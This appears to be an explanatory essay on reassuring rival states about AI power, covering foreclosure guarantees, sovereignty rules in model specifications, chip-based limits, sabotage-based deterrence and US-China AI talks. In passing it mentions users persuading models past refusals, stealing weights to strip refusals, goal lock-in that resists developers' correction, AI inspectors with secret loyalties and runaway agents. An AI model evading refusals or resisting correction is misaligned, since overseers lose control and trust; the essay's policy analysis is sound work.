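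Reducible costs are losses that a government can recover by keeping its promise, so they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could hand assets to a third party, which would return them only if the promise held. But if the third party returns everything on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to break its promise. One of Patell and Guest's answers is to keep a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

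The deposit would still have to be very large, and it might need to grow with the economy. A government with a decisive advantage might also take the deposit back by force, but it would then have to surprise the host and the victim at the same time, which is harder than surprising one of them.

### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee is a step taken now that makes a later use of power difficult or impossible, even if the owner comes to want it. If rivals were sure the guarantee worked, they wouldn't have to guess at anyone's future intentions.

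Patell and Guest describe two kinds of guarantee. A guarantee on capabilities would ensure that an AI system couldn't design a decisive weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack. A guarantee on propensities would ensure that the system refused to do these things, even if it was able to and its operator asked. An oracle offers part of a guarantee on capabilities, because it can't carry out an attack but could still design the weapon.

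Both kinds face four difficulties:

- **Steering behaviour.** Nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Users have often persuaded models to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Removing a dangerous ability isn't simple either, since it may develop as a by-product of general intelligence.
- **Verification.** A rival would have to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. It would also need to know that nobody had altered a system since the last inspection.
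- **Dual-use research.** An AI system that never touches a weapon may still invent the sensor or material that makes one possible. A guarantee strict enough to prevent this might also block a great deal of useful science.
- **Successor systems.** A system that keeps its limits might help to build one that has none. Each generation would have to refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the guarantee, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten of them.

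A reliable solution to the last problem would also be dangerous, because it would deliberately make it harder for developers to correct a system's goals after they discover a mistake. Somebody could also use it to lock in much worse principles than respect for other countries.

Dual-use research is the most serious difficulty for an oracle. Rivals fear what its owner might learn from it, and a limit on the oracle's actions does almost nothing to reduce that fear.

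### Sovereignty rules and hardware limits

Patell and Guest also suggest changes to AI systems themselves. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

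An American project could get around the rule by training a model without it. Patell and Guest think the rule would still be a useful signal, particularly if the government audited any removal, limited access to unrestricted models and could change the specification only through a public process. These steps wouldn't stop a determined president, but more people would have to take part, and some of them might object or talk to the press.

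The other proposal is to build limits into the chips that run AI. These "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" would prevent a chip from running systems with certain abilities. They would be harder to remove than trained refusals, since the owner would have to defeat the chip's protections. But the technology may take several years to develop, and it wouldn't stop a permitted system from doing research with military uses.

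Changes to the law could support either proposal. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, though the wording would matter. One bill, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by machines that took only a few hours.

The most speculative ideas concern weapons. An "active shield" could fire only after an enemy attacked, and "automatic degradation" would lock or destroy a country's own important assets if that country struck first. Both need a system that can identify who started a war, even when both sides have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that won't work inside a rival's borders would be easier to design, because it only has to detect its location.

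Patell and Guest don't expect any one measure to be enough. They hope that several together might reassure a rival that is uncertain, which is much easier than reassuring one that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Some measures might even cause alarm, since a rival could take a new rule about AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are nearly ready.

### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

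A preventive attack is an attack or act of sabotage meant to stop an opponent from gaining an advantage later. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival compares its loss from fighting now, *c*, with its loss from being at the mercy of an aggressive government later, *V*. If it thinks the second outcome has probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V*, so it attacks when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*.

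If defeat later would be ten times as bad as war now, the rival attacks once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. It can accept a higher chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage if it doubts that the United States will gain one. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first. The rival could then accept up to a 40 per cent chance of abuse, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 10 per cent.

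Another assumption in the model is that an attack always works. If it worked only half the time, the rival would suffer a war and still face half the original danger, so it would attack only if *p* exceeded 20 per cent. A government can therefore make an attack less tempting by protecting its data centres as well as by proving its good intentions. However, a rival may see strong protection as preparation for a bid.

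### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, propose relying on fear of sabotage instead of trust. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under their proposal, states would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because they would expect rivals to disable the project.

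The attacks would become more severe only if milder ones failed. A rival would begin with espionage, then secretly sabotage the project so that its AI performed badly. It could then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by missile strikes. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and those above ground can't withstand modern missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it before it was finished.

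They also want governments to keep the threat stable. States would explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, agree not to fortify data centres, and build them far from cities. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. Inspections would let rivals spare the data centres that run only ordinary consumer services.

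A building that houses an oracle, which can only answer questions, looks the same from above as one that houses an agent, which can also act. A rival that couldn't inspect the system might attack an oracle for fear that it was an agent. Even after a thorough inspection, a rival might attack if it thought the oracle's answers were dangerous enough.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give the whole prediction a probability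 of about 25 per cent.

The result is sensitive to small changes in his probabilities. Raising each by 10 points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points gives 15 per cent. On his figures, sabotage is therefore a real possibility, but not one that can be relied on.

Delaney collects several objections. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may never find an obvious moment to attack. China might also hold back because it feared nuclear escalation or expected to catch up. The United States might mistake China's threats for a bluff, or move its AI training to protected sites or spread it across many places.

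The first objection has fairly good replies. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. Mild sabotage could also serve as a warning and leave time to negotiate. The fear of escalation is harder to answer, because the plan works only if each side believes that the other will risk a war and that the war will stay small.

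The plan also makes limits harder to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want AI companies to try to build security that could keep out a superpower, partly because this would make rivals more nervous. But a rival that can get in to check an oracle may also be able to steal its weights. The rival could then remove the refusals and connect its copy to whatever it liked.

### When a preventive attack pays

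Whether an attack makes sense also depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues imagine a leader that can race ahead or agree to preserve rough equality, and a follower that can attack the leader's AI or wait. They assume the follower will never catch up, which makes waiting look worse than it would if the follower were closing the gap.

They work through two cases. If AI improves gradually, the follower does better to wait, because it can tolerate falling a little further behind and would lose more by attacking. If AI improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower may expect more harm from waiting than from war. For example, suppose the follower would lose 10 points in a war and 100 in a total defeat. It should wait if falling behind would lose it only 5 points, but attack if it sees a 30 per cent chance of total defeat, which is an expected loss of 30 points.

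Pruet and colleagues think AI progress could be abrupt in some areas, such as military planning. If a trap is visible only to someone who can look ten moves ahead, a country whose AI looks eight moves ahead will miss it, while one whose AI looks twelve moves ahead will see it and can set traps of its own. An oracle could do this kind of planning, so a limit on acting wouldn't remove the danger of a sudden jump in capability.

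Pruet and colleagues mention a third case, in which AI is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, but they don't work out whether the follower should attack. The answer probably depends on which areas those are and whether the follower can tell. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the follower would be totally defeated if the leader excelled at undersea sensing, and would lose 5 points if the leader excelled at anything else. The follower should then attack if it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that the leader excels at undersea sensing.

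Here, limiting which subjects a system covers could do more good than limiting its ability to act. An agent with no knowledge of undersea sensing would frighten the follower less than an oracle that excelled at it, provided the follower could confirm that the agent lacked that knowledge. Pruet and colleagues warn that confirming this may be very difficult, because discoveries made inside a small data centre could be essentially impossible to detect from outside.

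### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 are the closest thing the two countries have to a forum where they could discuss such limits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. A separate channel would let each side tell the other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House didn't specify which incidents would count, what information the two sides would share or when the channel would open.

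By 11 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had been established but the channel was still being built. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and methods for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". China's foreign ministry has also been positive, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role.

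Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two governments could agree on. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

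An incident channel could prevent a runaway agent from starting a war, if one side could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. It wouldn't show whether a secret military system had kept to its limits. The two countries would need inspections for that, and neither has publicly agreed to any. Regular talks could still help with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives each side new evidence of the other's intentions.

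Hendrycks and colleagues say that inspectors could use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips are still in place, and that a chip could measure signal delays to work out which country it is in. They also suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether a project had broken the rules, so that human inspectors wouldn't learn the project's secrets. But both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, and whoever built it might have given it a secret loyalty.

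### Four checks on a claimed limit

Anyone who hears that a system is limited can ask who could lift the limit, how quickly, who would notice, and whether unrestricted systems might exist elsewhere.

A hypothetical government runs an oracle in one guarded building. The answers appear only on screens, the oracle refuses questions about submarines and nuclear weapons, and an official must approve every question. The government announces these limits and says its rivals have nothing to fear. Here are plausible answers to the first three checks.

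| Limit | Who can lift it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers appear only on screens | The project's engineers, if ordered to | Days | People who work in the building |
| The oracle refuses certain subjects | Anyone who controls the weights | Quickly and cheaply | Perhaps only those who did it |
| An official approves each question | The government, by replacing the official | A day | The official and a few colleagues |

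The same government controls all three limits, so they give rivals little protection if that government changes its mind. They do protect against a careless employee or an outsider who gets hold of a password.

The government could make the limit more durable and easier for rivals to believe in by keeping the oracle's chips in a neutral country. It could also use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission from both the host and a rival. To lift the limit, it would then have to seize the building or defeat the chips' permission check, and the host would probably notice at once. Few governments would accept such a large loss of independence for their most valuable system.

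Even so, the government could keep a copy of the weights at home, or could have built an unrestricted agent in secret. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hidden system, and inspectors would find an existing one 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If inspectors who would find one only half the time find nothing, it falls to about 18 per cent. A rival that expected a hidden system to mean total defeat, and that would attack if the chance of one were above 10 per cent, would hold back after the better inspection but attack after the worse one.

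Better inspection of the computers would not take away answers the owner had already obtained from the oracle. If the owner had learned how to detect submarines before the inspectors arrived, it could keep using the method with ordinary software. A worried rival might therefore learn more by watching shipyards and drone factories, since the owner would still have to build something to find and sink the submarines.
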